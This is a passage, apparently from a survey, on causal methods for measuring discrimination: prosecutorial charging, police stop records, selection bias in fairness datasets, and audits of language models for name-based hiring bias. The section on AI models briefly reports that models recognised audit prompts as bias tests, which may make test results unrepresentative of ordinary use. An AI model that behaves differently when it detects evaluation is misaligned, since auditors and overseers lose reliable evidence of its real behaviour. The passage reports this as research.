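Gaebler and colleagues tested the theorem on invented data in which they knew the true effect. In each simulated jurisdiction, the police encounter 100,000 people, 30% of them Black. Officers see 30% of white people and 20% of Black people take part in a drug transaction. A past drug conviction appears in the records of 30% of white people and 40% of Black people. The remaining probabilities follow these equations, where each variable in words is 1 if true and 0 if not:

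P(arrest) = 0.1 + 0.3 × transaction + α × Black

P(report describes a transaction) = 0.2 + 0.6 × transaction + 0.1 × Black

P(charge, if arrested) = 0.2 + 0.4 × conviction + 0.2 × report + β × Black.

In the simulation, officers discriminate in whom they arrest (α) and in what they write (the 0.1). The prosecutor discriminates by β, which is the second-stage effect. Gaebler and colleagues set α and β to each of five values between 0.2 and 0.4 and simulated every combination 10,000 times.

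When the analysis adjusted for past convictions and the officer's report, the estimates centred on β at every level of discrimination in arrests, and 94% to 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. When the analysis left out the report, it underestimated the prosecutor's discrimination in all 25 combinations, and 1% to 30% of the intervals contained the true value.

The equations show where the error comes from when α = 0.2. Because officers arrest Black people on weaker grounds, only 33% of Black arrestees had taken part in a transaction, compared with 63% of white arrestees. The reports describe a transaction for 50% of Black arrestees and 58% of white arrestees. Such a report raises the chance of a charge by 20 points, so the 8-point gap lowers the Black charging rate by about 1.6 points (0.2 × 8), for a reason unrelated to the prosecutor's view of race. An analyst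 without the reports would estimate an effect of 18.4 points instead of the true 20. The error is small, but with about 24,000 arrests the confidence interval is narrow enough to miss the true effect most of the time.

In graph terms, arrest is a collider, because the officer's perception and the suspect's behaviour both affect it. Restricting the data to arrested people opens the path

prosecutor's perception ← officer's perception → arrest ← behaviour → report → charge.

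Holding the report fixed blocks this path. The analyst does not need to know how the suspect really behaved, because in this model behaviour can affect the charge only through the report. If the prosecutor also watched video of the encounter, behaviour would affect the charge through a second path, and the analyst would need to know what the video showed.

The direction of the error depends on the simulation's invented numbers. If officers exaggerated their reports on Black suspects by more than about 18 points, instead of the 10 in the simulation, they would report transactions more often for Black arrestees than for white ones. Leaving out the reports would then overstate the prosecutor's discrimination.

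### The charging study

Gaebler and colleagues then analysed real charging decisions in a large US county, using felony arrests from 2013 to 2019. The race analysis covers 25,918 arrests, 14,686 of Black people and 11,232 of non-Hispanic white people, although the article's introduction gives the total as about 20,000. The county had recorded both Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people as "white", so the researchers inferred Hispanic ethnicity from surnames. The gender analysis covers 34,871 arrests, 29,283 of men and 5,588 of women.

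The covariates include the alleged offences, the suspect's criminal history, and the place, date and time of the incident. They also include whether a weapon, a gang or an elderly victim was involved, and whether body-camera footage existed.

To check overlap, the researchers predicted each suspect's race, and separately gender, from the covariates. A predicted probability near 0 or 1 would mean that the other group had almost no comparable cases. Most probabilities were well away from 0 and 1, so they kept all the data. Some offences still have few comparable cases. The race data contain 13 kidnapping cases, only one with a white suspect, and the gender data contain three women arrested for forcible rape. For such cases, a regression relies on patterns in the rest of the data.

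The estimates come from a linear regression of the charging decision on race or gender and the covariates.

| Comparison | Raw charging rates | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 51% and 45% | +2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Black minus white | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points | −1.8 to 0.2 |

If subset ignorability holds and the linear model is suitable, prosecutors were slightly harsher on men than on women with similar cases, and treated Black and white suspects about equally.

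Subset ignorability probably does not hold exactly, as the researchers accept. The model predicts charging decisions well. Given one case that prosecutors charged and one that they did not, it ranks the charged case higher 86% of the time. But the data lack some information that prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence, and they record that footage existed but not what it showed. The article also does not list the individual prosecutor among the covariates, so differences among prosecutors could still confound the comparison.

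The researchers therefore asked how strong a missing variable would have to be to change the sign of each estimate. They used a method by Cinelli and Hazlett that measures strength by how much of the remaining variation in charging decisions the variable would explain, and how much of the remaining variation in race or gender. For comparison, they calculated the same two quantities for groups of variables they did have.

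| Missing variables as strong as | Gender estimate | Race estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | Sign could not change | Sign could not change |
| Weapon involved | Sign could not change | Sign could not change |
| Alleged offences | Close to the threshold | Sign could change |
| District | Close to the threshold | Sign could change |
| Everything except alleged offences | Sign could change | Sign could change |

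In the last case, the estimated effect of race could exceed 13 percentage points. Gaebler and colleagues call this scenario extreme and interpret their results as evidence that perceived race and gender have limited effects on charging in this county. This interpretation is reasonable if the missing evidence is unlikely to matter as much as the alleged offence or the district. The table does not show whether it does, and forensic evidence might well matter that much in some types of case. For race, the possible size of the effect is also more informative than whether its sign could change, because an estimate so close to zero can change sign without becoming important.

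*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) cites the study among benchmark tests, which it says are prone to omitted-variable bias and generally rely on an implicit assumption that analysts have all the relevant covariates. In the study, Gaebler and colleagues at least made that assumption explicit and tested how much their estimates depend on it.

Other evidence on charging is mixed. Gaebler and colleagues cite Rehavi and Starr's 2014 study of nearly 40,000 people in the federal system, which traced much of the racial gap in sentences to prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum terms. Two studies that did not depend on adjustment found little or no bias. In one, prosecutors read invented cases with randomly assigned race. In the other, a district attorney's office hid the suspect's race in police narratives before prosecutors made real decisions. These studies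 involve different places and charges, so they neither confirm nor contradict the county estimate.

### What the second-stage effect leaves out

The second-stage effect can be zero even when there is severe discrimination earlier. In the simulation with α = 0.2, the prosecutor ignores race when β = 0. In that case, 8% of the people police encounter would be charged if officers and prosecutors perceived them all as white, and 17% would be charged if they perceived them all as Black. The difference comes entirely from arrests and the wording of reports, and none of it appears in the second-stage effect.

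Bias in the wording of reports is easy to miss, because the analyst has to adjust for the report to estimate the prosecutor's discrimination correctly. In the simulation, biased wording raises a Black arrestee's chance of being charged by 2 percentage points (0.1 × 0.2). Adjustment treats a false statement in a report the same as a true one. It also hides bias in criminal history. If past policing gave Black residents longer records for the same conduct, a prosecutor who charges people with long records more often will charge Black residents more often for that conduct, and an analyst who adjusts for criminal history treats the difference in records as a legitimate difference between cases.

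Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this with an example from their own data. Prosecutors charged 748 of 1,637 people accused of possessing controlled substances, and they charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate. Yet 464 of the 748, or 62%, were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. If the community doesn't want such cases prosecuted, they write, the decisions have an unjustified disparate impact even without bias in charging.

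The total effect in this setting compares what happens at both stages when the perception of race is changed before the arrest. Gaebler and colleagues argue that it isn't a purer measure, because it also requires a starting point. The effect of race on arrest and charging combined is a total effect if the analysis begins when an officer stops someone. If the analysis begins when the officer first notices them, the same quantity is a second-stage effect among people who were stopped. Before that, the officer may have been patrolling the neighbourhood because of its racial composition. Even birth is not a natural starting point, since the parents' race came earlier. Gaebler and colleagues do not rank the possible starting points, which give measures of discrimination in different parts of the process.

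The records an analyst needs depend on the decision at which measurement starts. Arrest records can support an estimate of discrimination in charging. An estimate for arrest and charging combined requires records of everyone the police stopped, because using only those they arrested would introduce post-treatment bias.

The approach also requires that perceived race could change between the two decisions. This is easy to imagine when an officer makes the first decision and a prosecutor makes the second. It is sometimes possible when one person makes both, since an officer might stop a driver after glimpsing their skin colour, then see a name on the licence that suggests another race. But when one officer decides both to stop someone and to use force, such a change is usually hard to imagine. Gaebler and colleagues concede that measuring discrimination in such cases is challenging, and they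 single out police use of force, which is the subject of much of the public debate about race and policing.

Even with two decision-makers, it must be possible to change perceived race without changing the rest of what the prosecutor perceives. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* disputes that this is possible.

### When the decision-maker is an AI model

Subset ignorability is easier to defend when the decision-maker is a language model. A model that rates a job application responds only to the text it receives, apart from any randomness in how it generates an answer. Let Z be everything in that text except the signals of race or sex. If the auditor has the whole text, no unrecorded fact about the applicant can affect the rating, so ignorability holds by construction. (The whole text includes any hidden instructions, search results or stored memories that the system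 adds.)

Lack of overlap then becomes the obstacle, because no two real applications are identical except for the name. An auditor can create the missing case by having the model rate an application, changing the name, and having the model rate it again. This shows both potential outcomes for the same application, which records of human decisions never do.

Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel, who also worked on the charging study, ran such an audit with colleagues in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and an interview transcript, and made eight versions of each by changing names, pronouns and other signals of race and gender. To check that the treatment worked, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended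 ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. The models rated women slightly above men and non-white applicants slightly above white ones. Ratings of the original applications could not have shown that signals of race and gender caused these differences, because the groups might have differed in their qualifications.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen large language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real US job postings. The two applicants in a pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, and the model had to answer yes or no to a telephone interview for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023 and the oldest model tested, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). It treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, choosing the white name in 953 and the Black name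 in 443. Of the other thirteen models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. The two smallest gaps in favour of Black names are no longer significant after correction for the number of models.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias reversed because of training after 2023 that aimed to make models behave acceptably. The audit doesn't test this explanation, and the evidence for the reversal depends on a single model from 2023. For comparison, a field experiment at 108 large US firms found that human recruiters and their systems favoured white names by 1.6 points.

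Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a different result with five newer or similar models. They put 40 names on each of 12 invented profiles for hiring, 12 for lending and 12 for medical triage, and asked the models to rate each applicant, accept or reject them, or rank four together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale (interval 0.002 to 0.092), and the groups' shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. One of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the larger audit. Both findings can be right, because a second-stage effect is an average over particular files, and these audits used different files and instructions.

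The same experiment shows how an auditor's own design can violate ignorability. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring cases in which the Black and white names were attached to different applications. Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the difference the wording made fell to 0.01 once the comparison used the same applications.

Another difficulty is that models may recognize the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under names of different races, it always ranked them equal, as it did when the applications differed only in something like a hobby. When models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, 89% of their answers identified it, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. An obvious test may therefore reveal little about ordinary use. Disguised rankings, in which the applications also differed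 in quality, avoided most of this recognition and still showed no racial difference, but they could not rule out small differences, particularly in lending and triage.

Names are also an imperfect treatment. They carry associations with class and with being foreign, and a model that doesn't react to a name may still react to dialect or a photograph.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would measure only how the model responds to the attribute in the file it receives. The rest of the file stays fixed, including any effects of earlier discrimination, which can come from another model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries hardly changed, but the evaluative language varied subtly with the name, mostly in extreme cases. If a second model scores applicants from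 those summaries, an auditor who changes only the name in the summaries holds the biased wording fixed, just as adjusting for an arrest report holds fixed any bias in the report when studying a prosecutor's decisions. To capture both steps, the auditor has to change the name in the original résumé and rerun the whole system.

Changing a name cannot reveal bias in the labels a model learned from. Suppose a court's risk score predicts rearrest from the number of past arrests, and the police arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct. If the score does not use race, changing the stated race leaves it the same, and the audit finds no effect. But the extra arrests still raise Black defendants' scores, and the same police make the rearrests used to check the score's accuracy.

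## The view that selected records hide discrimination

Charging files cover only people the police arrested, and stop records cover only people officers stopped. If race influenced those decisions, an analyst who uses the records has already conditioned on a descendant of race before adding any controls. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this can hide discrimination in what the officer does next, and that adding controls often cannot reveal it.

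Their unit of study is the encounter, which begins when an officer sees a civilian. They ask what would have happened if a civilian of another race had been in the same place at the same time, behaving the same way. "Race" here includes everything that comes with it, such as skin tone, dialect and clothing. They hold fixed anything that happened before the encounter, including a decision to send more officers to Black neighbourhoods.

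### Four kinds of encounter

Let A = 1 if the civilian belongs to a minority and A = 0 if the civilian is white. Let M(a) = 1 if the officer would stop a civilian with A = a in that encounter, and M(a) = 0 otherwise. Every encounter is then one of four types, depending on the values of M(0) and M(1).

| | Officer would stop a white civilian | Officer would not stop a white civilian |
|---|---|---|
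| **Officer would stop a minority civilian** | Always stop (an assault) | Stop only if minority (jaywalking) |
| **Officer would not stop a minority civilian** | Stop only if white | Never stop |

Statisticians call these groups principal strata. Nobody can sort real encounters into them with certainty, because each encounter reveals only one of M(0) and M(1). The records of minority civilians mix the two groups in the top row, and those of white civilians mix the two in the left-hand column. An analyst who compares the two sets of records is therefore comparing different kinds of encounter.

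Suppose officers see 1,000 minority civilians and 1,000 white civilians who behave identically. In each group, 100 people commit an assault, 100 jaywalk and 800 do nothing notable. Officers stop everyone who commits an assault, but among jaywalkers they stop only minority civilians.

| Recorded stops | Number | Uses of force | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, assault | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Minority, jaywalking | 100 | 30 | 30% |
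| All minority stops | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All white stops (assault) | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Officers used force against 70% of minority assailants and 50% of white ones. They also used force against 30 minority jaywalkers, though they would have ignored white jaywalkers. The overall rates are still equal, so the records appear to show no bias, because officers used force less often against jaywalkers than against assailants, which lowers the minority average. With 200 jaywalkers in each group, the minority rate would fall to 43% and the records would appear to show bias against white people.

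An analyst who knew the reason for each stop could compare white and minority people stopped for assault and find the 20-point gap among them. But the records would contain no white jaywalkers to compare with the minority ones. Officers also act on things they may never write down, such as suspicion or a sense of threat.

### Which effect, and under what assumptions

Knox and colleagues complain that researchers who study police records seldom say which effect they are estimating. Let Y(a, m) be whether the officer would use force on a civilian of group a, where m is 1 if the officer stops the civilian and 0 if not. The example gives four different answers. The last also requires a guess about something that never happens, so we assume that officers would use force on 25% of white jaywalkers if they had to stop them.

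| Effect of race on force | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| In all encounters | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 5 points |
| In recorded stops | The same, given M = 1 | 23 points |
| In recorded minority stops | The same, given M = 1 and A = 1 | 25 points |
| Direct effect in recorded stops | E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) \| M = 1] | 15 points |

The raw comparison gives zero, which is wrong for all four. To do better, Knox and colleagues make four assumptions.

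1. Officers use force only in encounters that they record as stops.
2. Officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would ignore a minority civilian.
3. Officers use force at least as often in encounters where they would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian.
4. Among encounters with the same recorded circumstances, the civilian's race is as good as random.

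The second assumption fails if, for example, officers suspect white people in a mostly Black neighbourhood of having come to buy drugs. Knox and colleagues repeated their analysis excluding stops for suspected drug deals and got similar results. The fourth assumption, the most demanding, fails if police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and the analyst does not adjust for neighbourhood. Knox and colleagues want to show that selection remains a problem even if this assumption is true, though they do not insist that it is. They say that without it the range of possible effects is too wide to be informative.

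Let y₁ be the rate of force in minority stops, y₀ the rate in white stops, and ρ the share of minority stops that officers would not have made had the civilian been white. If the minority civilians in the records had been white, officers would have ignored a share ρ of them and used force on the rest at the white rate. So the effect of race in minority stops is

y₁ − (1 − ρ)y₀ = (y₁ − y₀) + ρy₀.

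The raw gap is too small by ρy₀. In the example, ρ and y₀ are both 0.5, so the error is 25 percentage points. The error is zero only if officers make no racial stops or never use force on white civilians.

The effect in all recorded stops is harder to determine, because it also depends on how officers would have treated the stopped white civilians had they belonged to the minority. Those are always-stop encounters, and the records give the minority rate of force only for a mixture. By the third assumption, the rate in always-stop encounters is at least y₁. It can be no higher than y₁/(1 − ρ), the value it would have if officers never used force in racial stops, and of course no higher than 100%. If p is the minority share of stops, the effect is therefore at least

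(y₁ − y₀) + pρy₀

and, as long as y₁ is no greater than 1 − ρ, at most

(y₁ − y₀) + pρy₀ + (1 − p)ρy₁/(1 − ρ).

In the example, these bounds are 17 and 33 points, and the true value is 23. They are "sharp", meaning the same data and assumptions cannot support a narrower range. But the analyst has to get ρ from another source, because almost any value fits the stop records equally well.

### The New York stops

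According to Knox and colleagues, a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer found racial bias in lesser uses of police force but none in lethal encounters. Fryer had argued that regression can recover the effect of race if race is as good as random given the control variables. Knox and colleagues reanalysed the part of the study that covers New York, where police recorded about 5 million pedestrian stops between 2003 and 2013. They kept Fryer's main model, which adjusts for the civilian's age, gender and behaviour, the precinct, the year and several features of the stop.

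Knox and colleagues did change one step in Fryer's analysis. To study a severe kind of force, Fryer had dropped all stops in which officers used only a milder kind. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 21.5% of all stops and 99.8% of stops with any force. Knox and colleagues put these stops back and counted them as stops without severe force. The change does not affect the results for force of any kind.

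They based their estimates of ρ on two earlier studies. Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss compared stops with the previous year's arrests for each race, precinct and type of crime. Their results imply that officers would not have made 32% of the stops of Black civilians had those civilians been white. Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff estimated that stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime 3.8% of the time for white civilians and 2.5% of the time for similar Black civilians. If always-stop encounters turn up evidence equally often for both groups, the Black rate must be at least (1 − ρ) × 3.8%, even if racial stops never turn up anything. So ρ is at least 1 − 2.5/3.8, or 34%.

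Using the lower figure, 32%, Knox and colleagues estimated the effect of race per 1,000 stops.

| Force at least as severe as | Black civilians, uncorrected | Black civilians, bounds | Hispanic civilians, uncorrected | Hispanic civilians, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of hands | 23.5 | 87.0 to 96.7 | 15.4 | 78.9 to 88.3 |
| Handcuffs | 4.0 | 16.6 to 19.1 | 0.4 | 13.1 to 15.3 |
| Drawing a weapon | 1.5 | 4.7 to 5.3 | −0.1 | 3.1 to 3.7 |
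| Baton or pepper spray | 0.07 | 0.17 to 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.05 to 0.07 |

For Hispanic civilians, the correction turns several estimates near zero into clear effects. Police used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in these records. The uncorrected method implies that 10% of those uses of force would not have happened if the civilians had been white, and the corrected method implies 39%. The correction also raises the estimated number of people officers handcuffed because of their race from about 10,000 to about 56,000.

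The 39% figure depends on the value of ρ. The correction is proportional to ρ, so each ten-point increase in ρ adds about nine points to the share of force that counts as discriminatory. If ρ were 16%, meaning that officers would have made the other 84% of the stops anyway, the share would be about 25%. The 32% estimate of ρ comes from stops in 1998 and 1999, before the period of the reanalysis. This estimate may be too low, as Knox and colleagues believe, because past arrests may reflect discrimination. It would be too high if arrests are a poor measure of what officers see on the street.

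The 39% figure also counts as discriminatory all force used in stops made because of race, even if the officer would have treated a white person the same way once the stop had begun. This is reasonable, since a white person would not have been stopped, but it means the figure does not measure how differently officers treat people after stopping them. The reanalysis does not cover shootings, so it provides no new estimate to compare with Fryer's finding on lethal force.

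Better data would remove the need for ρ. If researchers knew how many civilians of each group officers had encountered, they could multiply each group's rate of force by its rate of stops. In the worked example, this gives 50% × 20% = 10% for minority civilians and 50% × 10% = 5% for white civilians. The difference of 5 points is the true effect in all encounters. Knox and colleagues propose collecting such counts from highway cameras, which photograph every passing car whether or not police stop it. An analyst could then link the licence plates to records of stops, searches and force.

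Estimating the ratio of the two risks requires even less information. Qingyuan Zhao and colleagues developed a method that uses the stop records and the racial mix of encounters, without needing the share of encounters that end in a stop. In the example, minority civilians make up two thirds of stops but half of encounters, so they are twice as likely as white civilians to be in the records. Since force is used at equal rates against those stopped, their risk of force is also twice as high. Other researchers look for encounters that officers could not have chosen by race. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops before and after dark, when officers can see less of the driver, and Jeremy West studied which officers happened to respond to car accidents.

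### Do the biases have to cancel?

Subset ignorability, the condition behind the charging study, would justify using the raw comparison to estimate the direct effect. According to Knox and colleagues' analysis of stop records, if race is as good as random at the start of each encounter, this condition requires the mix of encounters in the minority records to have exactly the same potential for force as the mix in the white records.

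The condition fails in the worked example. If officers had perceived everyone in the records as white, they would have used force in 37.5% of the minority stops (the average of 50% and 25%) and in 50% of the white ones. If officers never stop people only for being white, the condition can hold only if they use force as often against jaywalkers as against assailants. If they do make some stops of that kind, it can hold by coincidence. In one of Knox and colleagues' invented cases, two sevenths of potential stops are for assault, four sevenths are for jaywalking and one seventh are stops only of white civilians. Suppose officers would use force on minority civilians in 100%, 75% and 50% of these cases. The average is then 83% both for the stops made of minority civilians (assault and jaywalking) and for those made of white civilians (assault and white-only stops). Almost any change to one of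 these numbers alone would make the two averages differ. Randomly assigning civilians to officers would not guarantee the condition, because the officers would still decide whom to stop.

If race is not as good as random, there is also omitted-variable bias. Knox and colleagues prove that subset ignorability then holds only if the two biases are equal in size and opposite in direction, and there is no reason to expect that they would be. In the worked example, the minority assailants whom officers meet would have to be more dangerous than the white ones, so that officers would use force on 75% of them if they saw them as white. This would offset the 25% for jaywalkers and restore the average of 50%.

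Gaebler and colleagues reply that the prosecutor perceives race only after the arrest, so the remaining risk is the familiar one that the prosecutor knows something the analyst does not.

Their simulation shows why the two biases can cancel without a coincidence. In it, the prosecutor sees only the suspect's race, criminal history and arrest report. Suppose two suspects have the same history and the same report, but police would have arrested one regardless of race and arrested the other for being Black. The prosecutor cannot tell which is which, so both cases have the same potential charging decisions. Once the analyst adjusts for history and report, the selection bias and the omitted-variable bias are both zero, so they cancel as the theorem requires.

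Knox and colleagues accept that subset ignorability holds automatically in some causal structures, namely those where race has no effect on stops or where no unrecorded factor affects both the stop and the use of force. They consider both conditions implausible for police violence, because one officer makes both decisions in the same state of suspicion or alarm.

In the first version of their reply, Knox and colleagues describe three successive counterexamples from Gaebler's team. They say the first left out any unrecorded cause of both decisions, the second, which Gaebler's team later withdrew, left out the effect of race on stops, and the third used numbers that happened to balance. They also admit that they had sometimes called their assumptions "necessary" in a way that could mislead.

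Gaebler and colleagues show that arrest records can fail to reveal discrimination in charging even when race is as good as random. Suppose police would arrest everyone in a population if they were Black but only half if they were white. Prosecutors would charge everyone they perceived as Black. They would also charge everyone they perceived as white, except among people whom police would arrest only if Black, of whom they would charge a share α. Police never arrest the white members of this last group, so the records are the same whatever α is. But the direct effect of race on charging is (1 − α)/3, which can be anything from zero to 33 percentage points.

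The two sides are partly answering different questions. Knox and colleagues mainly ask how much force would not have occurred if the civilian had been white from the moment the officer saw them. Gaebler and colleagues ask only about one later decision. An analyst could therefore correctly find no discrimination by prosecutors and a great deal by police in the same county.

Knox and colleagues disagree with Gaebler and colleagues about how often subset ignorability is close enough to the truth to be useful. Knox and colleagues have the better argument for the New York stops, because an officer's suspicion affects both the stop and the use of force, and the records hardly capture it. Gaebler and colleagues have the better argument when a second person decides from a file that the analyst can also read. Many studies fall between these cases, with a second decision-maker but an incomplete file.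 For these, Gaebler and colleagues would test how strong a missing variable would have to be to change the result, while Knox and colleagues prefer bounds. But the bounds depend on race being as good as random across encounters, and Gaebler and colleagues see little reason to believe this assumption when the analyst has only the information that prosecutors use.

### Selection in machine-learning data

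The datasets on which researchers test fair algorithms are selected records too. Many of these researchers aim for counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. Let W be a person's recorded characteristics, which the attribute may affect, and let Ŷ be an algorithm's prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | W = w, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | W = w, A = a)

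for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. A woman's predicted chance of repaying a loan, for example, must be what it would have been had she been born a man, with all the consequences that would have had for her education and income. Nobody observes those consequences, so researchers fit a causal model and calculate them.

Besides ruling out shared causes of the attribute and other variables, these models usually assume independent noise, meaning that the unrecorded background factors behind each variable are independent of those behind the others. Fawkes and colleagues show what the two assumptions imply together. Write the characteristics as W = f(A, U), where U stands for their background factors. Then W(a) = f(a, U), which varies between people only because U does. If U is independent of whatever determined A, then

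W(a) ⊥ A, for every a.

This is ignorability without any adjustment, as in a randomised trial.

Unconfoundedness usually fails in a selected dataset, even for sex, which is close to random at birth. Suppose 200 men and 200 women might apply to law school, and sex has no effect on their test scores. In each group, 100 have high scores and 100 have middling ones. All the men and all the women with high scores apply, but only half of the women with middling scores do.

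| Applicants | High scores | Middling scores | Share with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Women | 100 | 50 | 67% |

A model that assumes ignorability attributes the 17-point difference to sex, and so falsely implies that more of the male applicants would have scored highly if they had been women. Entry into the data is a collider here, because sex and score both affect it.

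Fawkes and colleagues conclude that a researcher who assumes ignorability in a dataset must defend one of three claims: that the data cover the whole population, that selection is unrelated to the attribute or to the characteristics (as in a random sample), or that selection depends on both in a way that makes its effects cancel exactly. The third claim requires the same kind of coincidence that Knox and colleagues refuse to assume.

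### A bound that can refute ignorability

The third claim has a consequence that researchers can sometimes check. Let M = 1 now mean that a person is in the dataset, and compare women (a) with men (a′). By Bayes' rule, the share of women in the dataset with W(a) = w is

P(M = 1 | W(a) = w, A = a) P(W(a) = w | A = a) / P(M = 1 | A = a).

The same expression with A = a′ gives the share of men in the dataset who would have had characteristics w as women. If ignorability holds in the dataset, the two shares are equal. If it also holds in the population, the middle terms are equal and cancel. That leaves

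P(M = 1 | W(a) = w, A = a) / P(M = 1 | A = a) = P(M = 1 | W(a) = w, A = a′) / P(M = 1 | A = a′).

For women, W(a) is simply W. The numerator on the right is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Therefore

P(M = 1 | W = w, A = a) ≤ P(M = 1 | A = a) / P(M = 1 | A = a′).

If women are half as likely as men to enter the dataset, then under ignorability no kind of woman can have more than a 50% chance of entering it. Otherwise the matching men would need a chance above 100%. In the law school example, women are 75% as likely as men to apply, but women with high scores always apply, so ignorability is false.

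Researchers rarely know anyone's chance of entering a dataset, but Bayes' rule turns the right-hand side into figures that they can look up:

[P(A = a | M = 1) / P(A = a′ | M = 1)] × [P(A = a′) / P(A = a)].

For the Adult data, this is (0.33/0.67) × (0.491/0.509) = 0.475. Fawkes and colleagues calculated the threshold for three datasets.

| Dataset | Women in the dataset | Women in the population | Threshold | Violation |
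|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33% | 50.9% | 0.475 | Proved |
| Law School | 43.8% | 49.7% | 0.753 | Plausible |
| German Credit | 31% | about 51.5% | 0.421 | Plausible |

(The shares given for the Law School data actually produce 0.789, so the published 0.753 may be a slip. The conclusion is the same with either figure.)

The violation is certain only for the Adult data, which include every woman who met the entry rules. A similar proof works wherever a fixed rule admits everyone of a certain kind and women are less likely than men to enter the data overall.

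Nobody has shown that any kind of woman had more than a 75% chance of entering the Law School data. The case against ignorability in those data is causal. Applicants are not a random sample of the population, their grades and test scores affect whether they apply, and there is no reason to expect an exact balance. Much the same is true of bank borrowers. But the German Credit data contain only 1,000 customers, so almost any kind of German woman had a tiny chance of being included. The test could therefore hardly detect a violation, however unusual the women in the sample were.

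The proof assumes that sex is as good as randomly assigned in the population. Fawkes and colleagues call this an approximation, and add that anyone who rejects it has even less reason to assume ignorability in a dataset. They do not apply the test to race, because they do not think race is as good as randomly assigned in any population.

### What remains of counterfactual fairness

If the model's counterfactuals are wrong, an algorithm that is fair according to the model may satisfy only demographic parity, which means that its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Fawkes and colleagues prove that such an algorithm satisfies demographic parity in the data. Under the model, Ŷ(a′) is independent of A, so the actual predictions for group a′ have the same distribution as the predictions group a would have received if its members had belonged to group a′. Counterfactual fairness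 makes this equal to the distribution of group a's actual predictions.

Demographic parity can be unfair in the way that counterfactual fairness was meant to prevent. Suppose the law school wants to admit half of its applicants from each group. It can take all 100 men with high scores but only 75 of the 100 women with high scores. Sex had no effect on scores, so admitting everyone with a high score would have been counterfactually fair, but it would have broken demographic parity. Under the model, the school therefore rejects 25 women whom it would have admitted if they had been men.

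Fawkes and colleagues give a similar example about disability. Suppose a disability halves the time a student can work each day, and someone with this disability still earns the grades to apply to law school. That person would probably have been an outstanding applicant without the disability. A model that assumes ignorability predicts that they would have resembled an average applicant without it, so it does not account for the disadvantage they overcame.

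The model's counterfactuals might instead describe people who would have entered the dataset whichever group they belonged to. These are the "always stop" cases, and no one can identify them. Or the counterfactuals might describe a change of sex at the moment of application. Grades and test scores are already fixed by then, so the correct method would be to change the recorded sex and leave everything else alone. Résumé audits take this approach, which does not need a model of how sex affects grades.

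The problem extends to methods that separate fair causal paths from unfair ones. Two well-known studies of path-specific fairness, one by Silvia Chiappa and the other by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, used the Adult data, so the conditions that would guarantee their results do not hold. When hours worked are a mediator, an entry rule based on them can also violate the Standard Fairness Model by creating a hidden link between hours and the attribute.

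A correct causal model may still be possible. It would have to let the background factors depend on the attribute, and researchers cannot learn how from the selected data alone. As with police stops, they need information about the people who are missing. Some of this information exists for the Adult data, because the original census file included people who worked no hours, and the researchers who built the dataset removed them. For law school, the information often cannot be recovered, because a woman who gave up on applying early may never have taken the admission test.

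## The view that race and sex cannot be isolated as treatments

Every estimate described so far assumes that it makes sense to ask what would have happened to someone as a member of another group. The statistician Paul Holland denied this in 1986. He argued that a drug can be a cause because the same patient could take it or not take it, whereas race and sex are attributes, and a person whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit" (quoted in Kohler-Hausmann 2019, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*). If Holland is right, Y(1) has no meaning for a member of group 0, so conditional ignorability is neither true nor false, and a race coefficient measures only an association.

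The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused a practical problem with a theoretical one, since we can define an effect we cannot measure. Nobody can remove the moon, but we understand what the tides would be like without it because we know from physics what else would stay the same. It is much less clear what else would stay the same if a person's race or sex were different. Kohler-Hausmann compares the question to asking how many people would have ridden the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. Clinton could have been inaugurated only if earlier events, such as voter turnout, had also been different, and the question doesn't specify which ones.

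Treating a decision-maker's perception of race as the cause answers Holland's objection, because an experimenter can change that perception by changing the name on a file. According to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, many epidemiologists reject race as an exposure, but some similarly accept an experiment that randomly assigns a race to invented patients and measures how clinicians treat them. Someone who agrees with Holland can accept such experiments as evidence of discrimination, and can accept observational records to the extent that they resemble an experiment.

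### Traits that make up the category

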